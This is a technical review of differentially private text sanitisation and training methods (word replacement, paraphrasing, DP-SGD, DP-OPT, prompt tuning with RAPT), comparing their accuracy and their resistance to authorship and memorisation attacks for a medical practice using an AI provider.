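A perfect classifier has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of 0. If nine reviews in ten are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate but has an MCC of 0. A similar formula gives the MCC when the classifier has to choose among ten authors. If each author wrote the same number of reviews and the classifier names each about equally often, an MCC of 0.90 means that it names the right author for about 91% of reviews, and an MCC of 0.28 means about 35%.

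Mattern and colleagues tested the two kinds of attacker that Meisenbacher and colleagues later used. The static attacker trains on unsanitised reviews by the ten authors, while the adaptive attacker trains on those reviews after they have been through the same sanitiser. For the results in the table, the sentiment classifier was also trained on text sanitised by the same mechanism.

| Text | Author, static (IMDb) | Author, adaptive (IMDb) | Sentiment (IMDb) | Author, adaptive (Yelp) | Sentiment (Yelp) |
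|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| MADLIB, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| MADLIB, ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| MADLIB, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| MADLIB, ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-2 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.30–0.33 |

On IMDb at ε = 10, the adaptive attacker kept 92% of its score on the original texts, while the sentiment classifier kept only 73%. At every setting in the table, on both datasets, MADLIB damaged the information the user wanted to share more than the information the user wanted to hide. Anyone who tested only the static attacker, which scored 0.28, would have thought the authors were fairly safe.

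Word replacement preserves much of a writer's style. It keeps the length and order of sentences, and Mattern and colleagues cite research showing that sentence structure alone can identify an author. They also tested a related mechanism that replaced only words in a vocabulary of about 10,000, which excluded stopwords. The adaptive attacker scored 0.97 to 0.98 on the resulting IMDb reviews, as high as on the originals. Stopwords are a familiar clue to authorship, so CusText+, which leaves them all unchanged, probably has the same weakness.

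Newer tests by Meisenbacher and colleagues support the same conclusion. Given the original reviews, their attacker correctly identified which of ten Yelp users had written each one 95% of the time. At ε = 1, where MADLIB's output looks like random words, the static attacker was right only 20% of the time, but the adaptive attacker was still right 73.5% of the time. The length of the reviews and faint traces of word choice that add up over 200 words may explain some of the adaptive attacker's success.

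However, ten authors with about a thousand reviews each are easy to identify. Meisenbacher and colleagues' 709 mental-health posts came from 50 writers, and even on the original text the attacker did no better than always naming the most frequent writer. This result cannot show how well the sanitiser worked, but it suggests that a provider would struggle to identify a patient who had written only a few messages. Patients who write often, or who have published a lot under their own names, are at greater risk.

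### Paraphrasing instead of replacing words

Mattern and colleagues propose using a language model to rewrite the whole text, so that sentence structure and length can change too. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on pairs of sentences where all five human judges agreed that one followed from the other. The model then rewrites each review one token at a time.

The noise comes from the way the model picks each token. It gives every token j in its vocabulary a score u_j and draws one with probability

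$$p_j=\frac{e^{u_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/T}}$$

A higher temperature T makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. The draw works as it does in SanText and CusText, but uses the model's scores instead of word similarity. If the program limits all scores to between 0 and 1, each draw satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2/T.

Privacy losses still add up across tokens when text is paraphrased. A paraphrase of n tokens has a total loss of nε, the same as word replacement under the strict local form, except that n is now the length of the output. Mattern and colleagues acknowledge that the total still grows this way, although their method removes the requirement for equal lengths.

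In their results, paraphrasing gave a better trade-off than MADLIB against the adaptive attacker. On IMDb, MADLIB needed ε = 6 to bring the author score down to about the same level as paraphrasing, and its sentiment score was then 0.22, compared with at least 0.40 for paraphrasing. On Yelp, the sentiment scores were 0.17 for MADLIB and about 0.3 for paraphrasing. An author score of 0.62 on IMDb still means the attacker was right about two times in three.

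The formal guarantee probably doesn't apply to the text Mattern and colleagues tested. Their lowest setting, labelled ε = 0.05, corresponds to T = 20. With scores between 0 and 1, no token could then be more than about 5% more likely than any other, so the output would be random tokens. But by a standard measure, the paraphrases at that setting were slightly more fluent than the original reviews on IMDb and only moderately less fluent on Yelp. The program must therefore have sampled differently from the method in the proof. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* reports that the same method, run at a stated ε of 10, turned a short product review into a string beginning "it didinder does". Mattern and colleagues' figures are therefore evidence about paraphrasing in general, but they can't be matched to a meaningful ε.

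A paraphrase can also keep the writer's style unless the model has instructions to change it. In *I Am No One* (2026), a model builds a profile of the author's style from five samples, then uses it to rewrite the text. On a dataset with ten authors, an attacker's score (out of 100) fell from 66 on the original text to 53 after plain paraphrasing and 26 after style-aware paraphrasing. A differentially private method at ε = 25 lowered the score to 7 but made the text unreadable. The style-aware method used Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on many ordinary computers, so the practice could rewrite messages without sending the originals anywhere.

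### Redacted and rewritten training data

Most recent research on memorisation in fine-tuned models has tested redaction or rewriting rather than random word replacement. It is still useful here because it measures how well models learn secrets that sanitisation misses.

In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They repeated these extra records between 1 and 64 times. After fine-tuning two models, they measured how likely each model was to produce the correct drug name for a given patient.

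Models trained on records stripped of names, addresses and other identifiers leaked the drug names about as readily as models trained on the originals, and more repetition made the leak worse. The redaction software didn't target drug names, although an unusual drug can identify a patient as surely as an address can. MADLIB could have a similar problem, because an invented word has no embedding and a carelessly written program would leave it unchanged.

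Zhao and colleagues got much better results by asking a language model to replace any rare detail with a plausible alternative. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the drug names stayed well hidden even after 64 repetitions. In their example, "Mabsartinib" became imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay, which made the record medically misleading. Using GPT-5.5 also sends the original text to its provider. Qwen3.5-4B, which a user could run locally, protected the drug names less well.

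Redaction software also misses some of the details it does look for. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations that contained invented personal details. Given only a person's name, their attack on the medical model found the right email address within 50 guesses 16% of the time, compared with 8% before fine-tuning. They then redacted the training data with Microsoft's Presidio software, which left nearly half of the location mentions in place and mistook quantities of medication for dates of birth. In about a third of the answers that needed personal details, the model trained on the redacted medical data wrote a placeholder such as "PERSON" instead of the detail the user had supplied.

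Testing a model once for such leaks may not be enough. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses researchers could extract from a model during training. Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other people's text with overlapping tokens. Later in training, this happened about three times as often as immediate memorisation. If the practice's sanitiser misses an address, a test that finds no leak on the day of training doesn't rule out one after the provider adds another customer's data.

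### Adding noise during training

Instead of changing the text, the party that trains the model can add noise to the training itself. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. As Hu, Habernal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Differentially Private Natural Language Models*, it changes how each batch of examples updates the model:

1. For each example x in the batch B, calculate the gradient, a vector that describes how the model's weights should change to fit that example better.
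2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C, so that no example can have too much influence.
3. Add up the shortened gradients, add bell-curve noise in proportion to C, and divide by the size of the batch.

With ĝ(x) for the shortened gradient and σ for the amount of noise, the update uses

$$g=\frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{x\in B}\hat g(x)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

The result satisfies the original form of differential privacy, except for a small probability δ that the usual limit fails. The length of the example doesn't matter, because the gradient limit applies to the whole example.

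DP-SGD usually protects each example separately, so a person who contributes many examples has less protection. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from user-level protection, which covers everything a person contributes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, DP-SGD used ε = 8 for one record, and the formal guarantee for 64 copies of a record is too weak to be meaningful. In practice, the drug names stayed hidden even at 64 copies, but the models trained with DP-SGD learned less from the medical records than models trained with most of the other methods.

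DP-SGD protects patients from people who use or steal the model, but not from the provider, which needs the practice's real messages to calculate the gradients.

*DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids sending the training data to the provider. A small language model on the user's own computer reads the examples and writes an instruction for the task, which the user then sends to the provider's larger model. Without noise, the instruction can reveal training examples. One instruction for sorting film reviews contained three of them copied almost exactly, including "Buy the movie milk when the TV cow is free".

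To prevent this, DP-OPT divides the examples into separate groups. Each group votes for the next token of the instruction, and the program makes a noisy choice among the ten tokens with the most votes. A single example can change only one group's vote, so it has little influence on the instruction. The total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens in the instruction and doesn't depend on the length of the training texts.

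Hong and colleagues tested DP-OPT at ε = 8 on four classification tasks. The local model was Vicuna-7b, and the provider's model was OpenAI's DaVinci-003. Average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 82.2% for the same method without noise and 76.3% for a basic instruction that used no private data. Most of the gain over the basic instruction came from one task, sorting questions by type, where accuracy rose from 52% to 69%. On film reviews the basic instruction did just as well, so a user with a simple task may not need private examples.

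They also compared DP-OPT with prompt tuning by DP-SGD, which averaged about 71%. That comparison gave DP-OPT an advantage, because the tuned prompts ran on a smaller model, Vicuna-7b. When both methods used Vicuna-7b, DP-OPT was better at sorting questions but worse on the other three tasks.

| Method | Who sees the real training text | Whom it protects against | What the basic guarantee covers |
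|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement on the user's device | Only the user | The provider and anyone who later gets the text or the model | One word |
| DP-SGD run by the provider | The user and the provider | People who use or steal the finished model | One training example |
| DP-OPT | Only the user | The provider and anyone who later gets the instruction | One training example |

DP-OPT is the better way for the practice to use old messages if a written instruction is enough for the task and the practice has a computer that can run the local model. But the method protects only the training examples. The practice must still send the provider each new message it wants to sort, along with the instruction, and DP-OPT does not hide the message's contents.

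## Accuracy when a whole model is trained on sanitised text

If the practice can't run DP-OPT's local model, it can upload its old messages in sanitised form and have the provider train a classifier on them. Full training lets the model adapt to odd words more than prompt tuning does. Even so, the loss of accuracy ranges from almost none to total, depending on the task, the noise, the amount of text and whether the provider receives words or noisy vectors.

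### Noise in training, in use or in both

A user can sanitise the training examples, the new messages the finished model will classify, or both. The training examples alone are enough if the user gets the finished model back and runs it privately, and the new messages alone are enough if the provider trained the model on public text. The practice has to sanitise both.

Sanitising both the training text and the new messages can give better accuracy than sanitising only the new messages, because the model learns during training what sanitised text looks like. Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *With Privacy, Size Matters*, measured this with a classifier that identified which of 50 Yelp users wrote a review. They sanitised the reviews at ε = 3 with 1-Diffractor, the mechanism that adds noise along a single line of words. The classifier identified the right author for 24.5% of the sanitised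 reviews when trained on original reviews, and for 52.8% when trained on sanitised ones. This classifier simulated an attacker, but one that does a task for the user should benefit in the same way.

Feyisetan and colleagues tested noise in training and noise in use separately. They used MADLIB with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and a BiLSTM, a small network that reads text in both directions, on three tasks:

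- **IMDb:** decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The reviews average about 240 words.
- **Enron:** decide which of ten people wrote an email.
- **InsuranceQA:** pick the right answer to a question about insurance. The questions average seven words.

Sanitising the training text lowered the film-review classifier's accuracy by less than 2%, and sanitising the test text instead also did little harm. Performance fell more on the other two tasks, and most on InsuranceQA.

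Length probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a review contains 21 opinion words, and after sanitising each has a 60% chance of indicating the right sentiment and a 40% chance of indicating the wrong one. A majority vote of those words would classify the review correctly about 83% of the time. A question such as "Does Medicare cover dentures?" depends on two words. If each has a 60% chance of surviving, both survive only 36% of the time.

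The loss on Enron is partly good news, because a mechanism that hides who wrote a text ought to make that task harder.

The 2% figure is hard to apply elsewhere because Feyisetan and colleagues give it in their abstract without a value of ε. If their software used an approximate search, as Carpentier and colleagues suspected, a user with an exact search would also get different text at the same ε.

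### BERT at six noise levels

Qu and colleagues sanitised both the training and the test text, and compared results using words with results using noisy vectors. For SST, they trained BERT on 67,000 film-review sentences and had it classify 872 others. For QQP, they trained it on 363,000 pairs of Quora questions to classify whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. With the original text, BERT's accuracy was 92.9% on SST and 91.1% on QQP.

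| η | SST tokens unchanged | SST, words | SST, vectors | QQP, words | QQP, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5% | 49.2% | 51.3% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| 75 | 10.8% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| 100 | 34.0% | 70.3% | 53.0% | 72.4% | 63.2% |
| 125 | 63.5% | 83.6% | 56.1% | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| 150 | 85.0% | 89.7% | 56.7% | 87.6% | 64.5% |
| 175 | 95.1% | 91.5% | 59.8% | 89.8% | 63.5% |

The QQP figures look better than they are because 63.2% of the pairs are not duplicates, so a model that always answers "no" would get that score. At η = 100, BERT kept about 46% of its advantage over guessing on SST, but only a third on QQP. As with InsuranceQA, exact terms matter more when the task is to compare short questions.

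A user who sends words needs η = 150 to keep the loss below five points on either task, and at that setting 85% of the tokens are unchanged. At η = 100, two thirds of the tokens change and the loss is 19 to 23 points.

BERT learned very little from vectors, even under the lightest noise. It had not been trained on input so far from any real token. A BiLSTM with no earlier training on clean text did slightly better than BERT on vectors, reaching 62% accuracy on SST and 70% on QQP at η = 175. BERT did much better than the BiLSTM on words.

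A provider that receives vectors could still get the accuracy shown in the columns for words by running the nearest-word search itself and training on the resulting words.

Qu and colleagues also tried a design in which the user's device runs most of BERT, condenses each sentence into a single vector and adds noise to that vector. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points even at η = 175, and they dropped the design. The provider can't train the layers on the user's device without seeing the original text, so those layers never adapt to the noise. A noisy sentence vector also can't be replaced with its nearest neighbour, because there is no vocabulary of sentences to search. The same η means something different for sentence vectors, so the comparison with tokens is only rough.

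### Further pretraining on sanitised public text

BERT had difficulty with noisy input, so before training it on the user's examples, Qu and colleagues trained it for up to a million further steps on public books and Wikipedia articles that they had sanitised themselves. They added the noise only to get BERT used to it, not to protect anyone's privacy. They still had the original texts, so they could use them as training targets.

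BERT originally learned by filling gaps in text. The extra training works the same way, except that the text around the gaps is sanitised. For each gap, the program reduces the loss

$$L=-\sum_{v} q(v)\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, and q(v) is the target. The three training objectives differ only in the target. Suppose the hidden word was "cough" and the sanitiser had turned it into "sneeze".

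1. **Predict the sanitised token.** The target is "sneeze".
2. **Predict a range of sanitised tokens.** The program sanitises "cough" ten times, and each result counts in proportion to how often it came up.
3. **Predict the original token.** The target is "cough", so the model practises undoing the noise.

The table gives the gain in accuracy over ordinary BERT, in percentage points, averaged over the six noise levels.

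| Objective | SST, vectors | QQP, vectors | SST, words | QQP, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised token | 15.8 | 13.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Range of sanitised tokens | 15.9 | 13.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Original token | 17.3 | 14.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With vectors, the extra training to predict the original token raised accuracy on SST from 60% to 87% at η = 175. At η = 75, vectors overtook words on QQP, with 71% against 67%, but from η = 125 upwards words were better on both tasks.

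The gains for words were small, and the largest on QQP was about four points, at η = 100. None of the gains on SST was statistically significant, and one percentage point there is about nine sentences. Qu and colleagues also saved each model every 200,000 steps and kept the version that did best after fine-tuning, which could by itself produce a gain of that size.

Yue and colleagues got similar results with SanText. They trained BERT to predict the original tokens in sanitised Wikipedia text, using about a sixth as much text as BERT's initial training. Accuracy on film reviews and on QNLI's question-and-passage pairs rose by 1.0 to 2.2 points.

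Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to predict original tokens from sanitised surroundings can also be used to reconstruct the original text. When they used the new model to guess masked words, its success rate was never more than half a percentage point above ordinary BERT's. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attack doesn't use the substitute for the word being guessed. The extra training can't weaken the formal guarantee, but it does give the provider a better tool for guessing the original words.

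Qu and colleagues used the same η for the extra training as for the user's text, so a provider following their method would need a separate model for each noise level its customers choose.

### Why the embedding layer had to stay frozen

In early trials, but not later, Qu and colleagues let the extra training adjust BERT's token embeddings along with the rest of the network. The embeddings changed so that noise at the same η was less likely to turn one token into another. Accuracy improved, but only because the sanitiser was now protecting less of the text.

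The simplest way for this to happen is for training to push all the embeddings further apart. Suppose it multiplies every embedding by s. The distance from the noisy point to any candidate word v is then

$$\lVert s\varphi(v)-(s\varphi(w)+z)\rVert=s\,\Bigl\lVert \varphi(v)-\Bigl(\varphi(w)+\frac{z}{s}\Bigr)\Bigr\rVert$$

The right-hand side describes the old table with noise s times shorter, which is the same as raising η to sη. If training stretched BERT's table by a factor of 1.75, a user who set η = 100 would effectively get η = 175. The share of unchanged tokens would rise from 34% to 95%, and accuracy on SST from about 70% to 92%. Real training wouldn't stretch the table so evenly, but stretching it would still lower the training loss.

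The metric guarantee doesn't prevent this. The inequality still holds at η = 100, but its limit rises with the distance between words, and those distances have grown. Qu and colleagues therefore froze the embedding table and trained only the provider's part of the network.

A user who downloads a new embedding table from a provider should measure again how often the perturbation leaves words unchanged. Scaling every vector to length 1 would rule out simple stretching, but training could still spread the vectors out in different directions.

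### SanText and CusText

Yue et al. and Chen et al. also trained BERT on sanitised text and tested it on text from the same sanitiser. Without sanitising, accuracy was 90–93% on both tasks. The meaning of ε differs between rows, so the table gives that meaning alongside the results.

| Mechanism | Tested by | What ε applies to | SST-2, ε = 1 | SST-2, ε = 3 | QNLI, ε = 1 | QNLI, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
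| SanText | Yue and colleagues | One unit of distance | 51.0% | 83.7% | 53.7% | 81.2% |
| SanText+ | Yue and colleagues | One unit of distance, sensitive words only | 78.0% | 85.2% | 77.0% | 81.3% |
| SanText | Chen and colleagues | The largest distance in the vocabulary | 50.1% | 50.9% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| CusText | Chen and colleagues | Any two words in a group of 20 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
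| CusText+ | Chen and colleagues | The same, except stopwords | 75.0% | 76.8% | 75.3% | 77.4% |

The results on QNLI follow the same pattern as those on the film reviews. SanText+ scores 23 points higher than SanText at ε = 1 but only 0.1 points higher at ε = 3.

Both groups also used MedSTS, a set of sentence pairs from clinical records, which is the closest of these datasets to the practice's messages. The model predicts how similar human judges found the two sentences, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and their ratings. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the correlation was 0.85 on the original text. With SanText, it fell to 0.04 at ε = 1, 0.54 at ε = 2 and 0.82 at ε = 3. Chen and colleagues got 0.50 to 0.52 with CusText, compared with 0.76 on the original text.

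The recovery at ε = 3 may be partly due to the small vocabulary. Yue and colleagues' vocabulary for MedSTS had only 3,320 words, so SanText had far fewer unrelated words to choose from. The practice's patients would use many more words than that.

### More text

Random errors tend to average out over many examples, so a larger training set should make up for some of the noise. Meisenbacher and Matthes tested this by training DeBERTa-v3-base, a small successor to BERT, on between 10% and 100% of several datasets. They again used 1-Diffractor, whose ε is not comparable with MADLIB's. Each cell shows the accuracy with 10% of the examples, then with all of them.

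| Dataset and full size | Original text | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 120,000 articles | 92.3% → 94.5% | 88.8% → 91.8% | 91.1% → 93.9% |
| MNLI, 393,000 sentence pairs | 87.1% → 89.4% | 75.9% → 81.6% | 85.0% → 87.8% |
| Twitter, 1 million tweets | 91.2% → 97.3% | 80.9% → 86.3% | 89.4% → 95.4% |

More training text raised accuracy on every task but didn't always narrow the gap. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the gap at ε = 0.5 shrank from 11 points to 8. Only the first sentence of each pair was sanitised, so the loss would probably be larger with both. On the tweets, the gap grew slightly, from 10 points to 11. A program had labelled the tweets as positive, neutral or negative by looking up their words in a list, and more examples can't restore those words if the sanitiser replaces them.

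On all three datasets, a classifier trained on a tenth of the original text was more accurate than one trained on all of the text sanitised at ε = 0.5. A practice that could get consent to use a tenth of its messages might therefore get a more accurate classifier by training on those unsanitised than by sanitising all of its messages, as long as it ran the finished classifier on its own computers.

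More text also helps attackers. When the Yelp reviews were sanitised at ε = 0.5, a classifier identified the correct author out of 50 candidates 5% of the time with a tenth of the reviews and 29% of the time with all 22,000.

### Larger models

The experiments with MADLIB, SanText and CusText date from 2019 to 2023 and use small models. The usual version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, and a practice with one good graphics card could train it without a provider. Sending sanitised text to a provider makes more sense for models too large to train locally, but researchers have tested few of those. In May 2026, *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* still measured accuracy by training DeBERTa-v3-base on customer reviews.

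Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used models as large as Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection*. Their sanitiser lists 30 similar words for each word, adds random noise to the similarity scores and picks the word with the highest resulting score. Llama 3 was more accurate than Llama 2 and less affected by the noise. Accuracy at classifying film reviews rose and fell without depending much on ε.

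They also checked whether training on sanitised text harms a model's other abilities. After Llama 3 was trained to summarise dialogues using sanitised examples, it scored only 0.15% lower on an instruction-following test than after training on unsanitised ones.

These results apply to fairly light sanitising. Yu and colleagues treat only the rarest 20% of tokens as sensitive, compared with 90% for SanText+, and replace other tokens 30% of the time. Their replacement lists also leave out the original word, so a provider that sees a sensitive word knows the user didn't write it.

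In *PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), the user's device runs the first few layers of the model, which stay frozen, and sends noisy vectors to the provider. The labels stay on the device. The provider trains a small set of added weights, so this is not quite full training. PrivTune adds noise in a chosen direction rather than evenly, and adds less to tokens that matter for the task. RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) reached 92.5% accuracy on film reviews, a loss of 3.3%, while attackers recovered about 10% of the tokens. These results are much better than those Qu and colleagues got with vectors.

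However, the attackers in this test did not know how PrivTune chooses its noise. Tong and colleagues' attacks on SanText+ and CusText+ worked so well because they used that kind of knowledge. The formal guarantee is also doubtful, because PrivTune gives different tokens noise with different spreads, and the ratio between two such noise densities grows without limit as points get farther away.

The drop in accuracy still varies a lot from task to task. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) replaces tokens for a different purpose, to stop attackers from reconstructing text from the updates that participants share during joint training. Across its classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 64% to 94% with the original text and from 45% to 92% with the substitutes.

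Models trained on sanitised text have more trouble writing text than classifying it. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions using text sanitised by the older methods that add noise to vectors, the models' answers scored close to zero for overlap with the correct answers. A classifier can use the rest of a message to make up for a few wrong words, but a model writing an answer chooses each word based on the ones before it, so early mistakes can spread through the whole text.

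## Accuracy when prompts are tuned on sanitised text

Prompt tuning requires fewer resources from the provider than full training, but it can lose far more accuracy on sanitised text. Most of the evidence comes from RAPT, a system Li and colleagues designed. In their 2023 survey, Hu and colleagues list it as the only study of private prompt tuning among the methods that add noise to embeddings, and no independent group seems to have repeated its experiments since.

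RAPT's users sanitise both their training examples and their new messages with MADLIB, with or without the part-of-speech rule. The provider trains only the prompt vectors, which for BERT contain about 120,000 numbers. Li and colleagues tested RAPT with BERT and T5, both early Google models, on film-review sentences (SST), pairs of Quora questions (QQP) and British customer reviews from Trustpilot (TP-UK). They use the symbol η for ε.

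On the original film reviews, BERT with a tuned prompt was right 88.3% of the time. At ε = 175, where MADLIB replaces only about 5% of the words, accuracy fell to 68.8%. It was 55.6% with 45% of the words replaced and 46.3%, no better than guessing, with 94% replaced. With full training, accuracy fell much less at ε = 175, from 92.4% to 89.7%.

Word replacement alone is very unlikely to explain a loss of almost 20 points. If each word has a 5% chance of changing, a 20-word sentence has a 36% chance of staying intact. For accuracy to fall from 88.3% to 68.8%, the model's answer would have to become a coin toss for about half of all sentences, or four in five of those with any change. But most replacements fall on words that carry no opinion. Full training also reached 89.7% at the same noise level, so the text still contained the information the task needed, and the model failed to use it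 with the tuned prompt.

### Four ways of adapting the same model

The first of two published versions of Li and colleagues' study compared four ways of adapting BERT. Prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors at every layer of the model, not just at the input. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted between the model's frozen layers. The table shows accuracy at ε = 175, without the part-of-speech rule.

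| Method | Film reviews (SST) | Question pairs (QQP) | Customer reviews (TP-UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 50.2% | 73.4% | 83.6% |
| Prefix-tuning | 52.6% | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| Adapters | 59.7% | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Full training | 89.7% | 88.2% | 90.5% |

On the original text, prompt tuning scored 88.3%, 87.7% and 88.7% on the three tasks, so the loss from sanitising ranged from 38 points on the film reviews to 5 on the customer reviews. Customer reviews are often several sentences long, so a few odd words affect the result less. They may also be mostly positive, in which case a classifier could score well without learning much.

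On all three tasks, accuracy was higher when the provider could change more of the model. Prefix-tuning trains about 0.7 million parameters, compared with about 86 million for full training.

Prompt tuning on the film reviews reaches 50.2% accuracy in the first version and 68.8% in the later version, at the same noise level. Both are large losses, but the 19-point gap between two runs of one experiment means that much of the loss depends on how the provider runs the training. Full training reaches 89.7% in both versions, so the researchers may have reused that figure.

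The results on question pairs also suggest that the training itself was failing. At ε = 75 and 100, the tuned prompt scored 55.4% and 59.1%. Always answering "no" scores 63.2% in the version of the dataset that Qu and colleagues used, so the model had apparently not learned which answer was more common. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for all the methods on these tasks. Prompt tuning usually needs a much higher rate than full training.

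Full training did poorly in their tests too, with 51.4% accuracy on the film reviews at ε = 100. Qu and colleagues got 70.3% with the same kind of model and noise. The two results were much closer at ε = 175, at 89.7% and 91.5% respectively.

### Why a frozen model has trouble with odd words

Poor settings probably explain only part of the loss, because a prompt is also a limited tool. When a transformer such as BERT updates its representation of a word, it gives every word in the input a score s and turns the scores into weights. With a tuned prompt in front of the text, the weight of word j is

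$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{p\in\text{prompt}}e^{s_p}+\sum_{k\in\text{text}}e^{s_k}}$$

In the first layer, changing the prompt changes only the first sum in the denominator shared by all the words, so the ratio between the weights of two words in the text, e to the power s_j − s_k, stays the same. If the sanitiser has turned "burger" into "pulitzer", and the frozen model gives "pulitzer" three times as much weight as "eat", no prompt can change that ratio in this layer. The prompt has more influence in later layers, where it has already mixed with the text, but the provider still can't directly train the model to pay less attention to words that don't fit. Full training can do this because it can change the scores.

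Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu (2022) found the same difference with another kind of noise in *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*. They corrupted financial texts and had models classify the sentiment. As the noise increased, prefix-tuning lost significantly more accuracy than full training on most of the corrupted datasets, and its scores often varied more. The researchers give the same explanation, that full training can adapt the model's weights to the noise and prefix-tuning can't.

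LoRA, which many providers now use instead of prompt tuning, may do better because it adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights and so can change the scores. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which LoRA was more robust to noisy text than full training. But Cohen and colleagues also trained models with LoRA, adapters and a third method on clean questions from bank customers, then tested them on questions with swapped words. Accuracy dropped sharply as the training set shrank, in some cases by more than 50% with fewer than 1,000 examples. Unlike a RAPT model, these models had not seen noisy text in training. Still, the medical practice is more likely to have a few thousand labelled messages than the 67,000 examples in the film-review training set, so Li and colleagues' figures may be optimistic for it.

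Training fewer numbers can help if the practice also randomises its labels. According to *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), LoRA's limited capacity makes it harder for a model to memorise wrong labels, and the model learns the real patterns first. The paper also presents a method that detects wrong labels in news articles with an F-score of 91%. A provider could use such a method to find labels a customer had randomised, although sanitised text would make this harder.

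### Results that change from run to run

Prompt tuning is unstable even on clean text. Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023), in *PTP*, trained the same model five times on each of three tasks, changing only the random starting point. The variance of the scores was 8 to 12 times as large with prompt tuning as with full training. They also plotted how the training loss changed as they moved the input embeddings slightly, and found sharp peaks close to the original input. A small change in the text can therefore cause a large change in the loss, and sanitising makes much larger changes than these.

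Their remedy is to train on noisy inputs as well as clean ones. After each ordinary training step, the program alters the same example and takes a second step with the original label. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this raised BERT-Large's accuracy on clean text from 75.8% to 76.4% when the program replaced words, to 77.3% when it added random noise to the embeddings, and to 78.3% when it moved the embeddings in the direction that increased the loss most. Cohen and colleagues explain that the last method works best because random noise is usually almost perpendicular to that direction, so it rarely tests the model where it is weakest.

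Noise helped in these experiments but did great harm in RAPT's. One difference is that Chen, Huang and Cheng also always trained on the clean example, which RAPT's provider never receives. The provider could still move the embeddings of the sanitised text in the most damaging direction, and this would not reduce the user's privacy because it is post-processing. Nobody seems to have tested whether doing so would make up for the harm done by the noise.

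### Reconstructing plain tokens

Li and colleagues' own remedy is to train the model on a second task, recovering the original words from sanitised ones. Qu and colleagues had trained BERT to do this, but RAPT's provider can't use private text for the task because it must not see the originals. RAPT therefore uses "plain tokens", a sequence of arbitrary words containing nothing private.

1. The user picks 40 tokens at random. One sequence begins "erect langley bain jazz business refrigerator".
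2. The user's device puts this sequence in front of every training example and sanitises the two together, with fresh noise each time.
3. The provider runs the frozen model on the prompt vectors, the sanitised plain tokens and the sanitised text.
4. The outputs for the text go to the usual classifier, which predicts the label. The outputs for the 40 plain tokens go to an extra output layer, which predicts what those tokens were before sanitising.
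5. The provider adjusts the prompt vectors and the output layers to do better at both tasks.

If the correct label is y, and the original plain tokens are k₁ to k₄₀, the training reduces

$$L=-\log q(y)-\sum_{i=1}^{40}\log p_i(k_i)$$

where q(y) and p_i(k_i) are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answers. The provider discards the extra layer after training.

The plain tokens don't weaken the protection of the private text. They give the provider thousands of examples of how the sanitiser changes 40 known words, but the provider could produce such examples itself because the procedure is public. If the user had kept ε secret, the examples could help the provider estimate it.

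The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the plain tokens added for BERT in the first version of the study, at ε = 175 and without the part-of-speech rule.

| Method | Film reviews | Question pairs | Customer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 25.1 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| Prefix-tuning | 34.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Adapters | 29.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Full training | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

With plain tokens, adapters reached 89.5% accuracy on the film reviews, almost as much as full training without them. Plain tokens greatly improved accuracy where training had failed, but made very little difference where it had worked. They also didn't solve the problem for text with heavy noise. At ε = 100, where about two thirds of the tokens change, prompt tuning still scored 49.4% on the film reviews.

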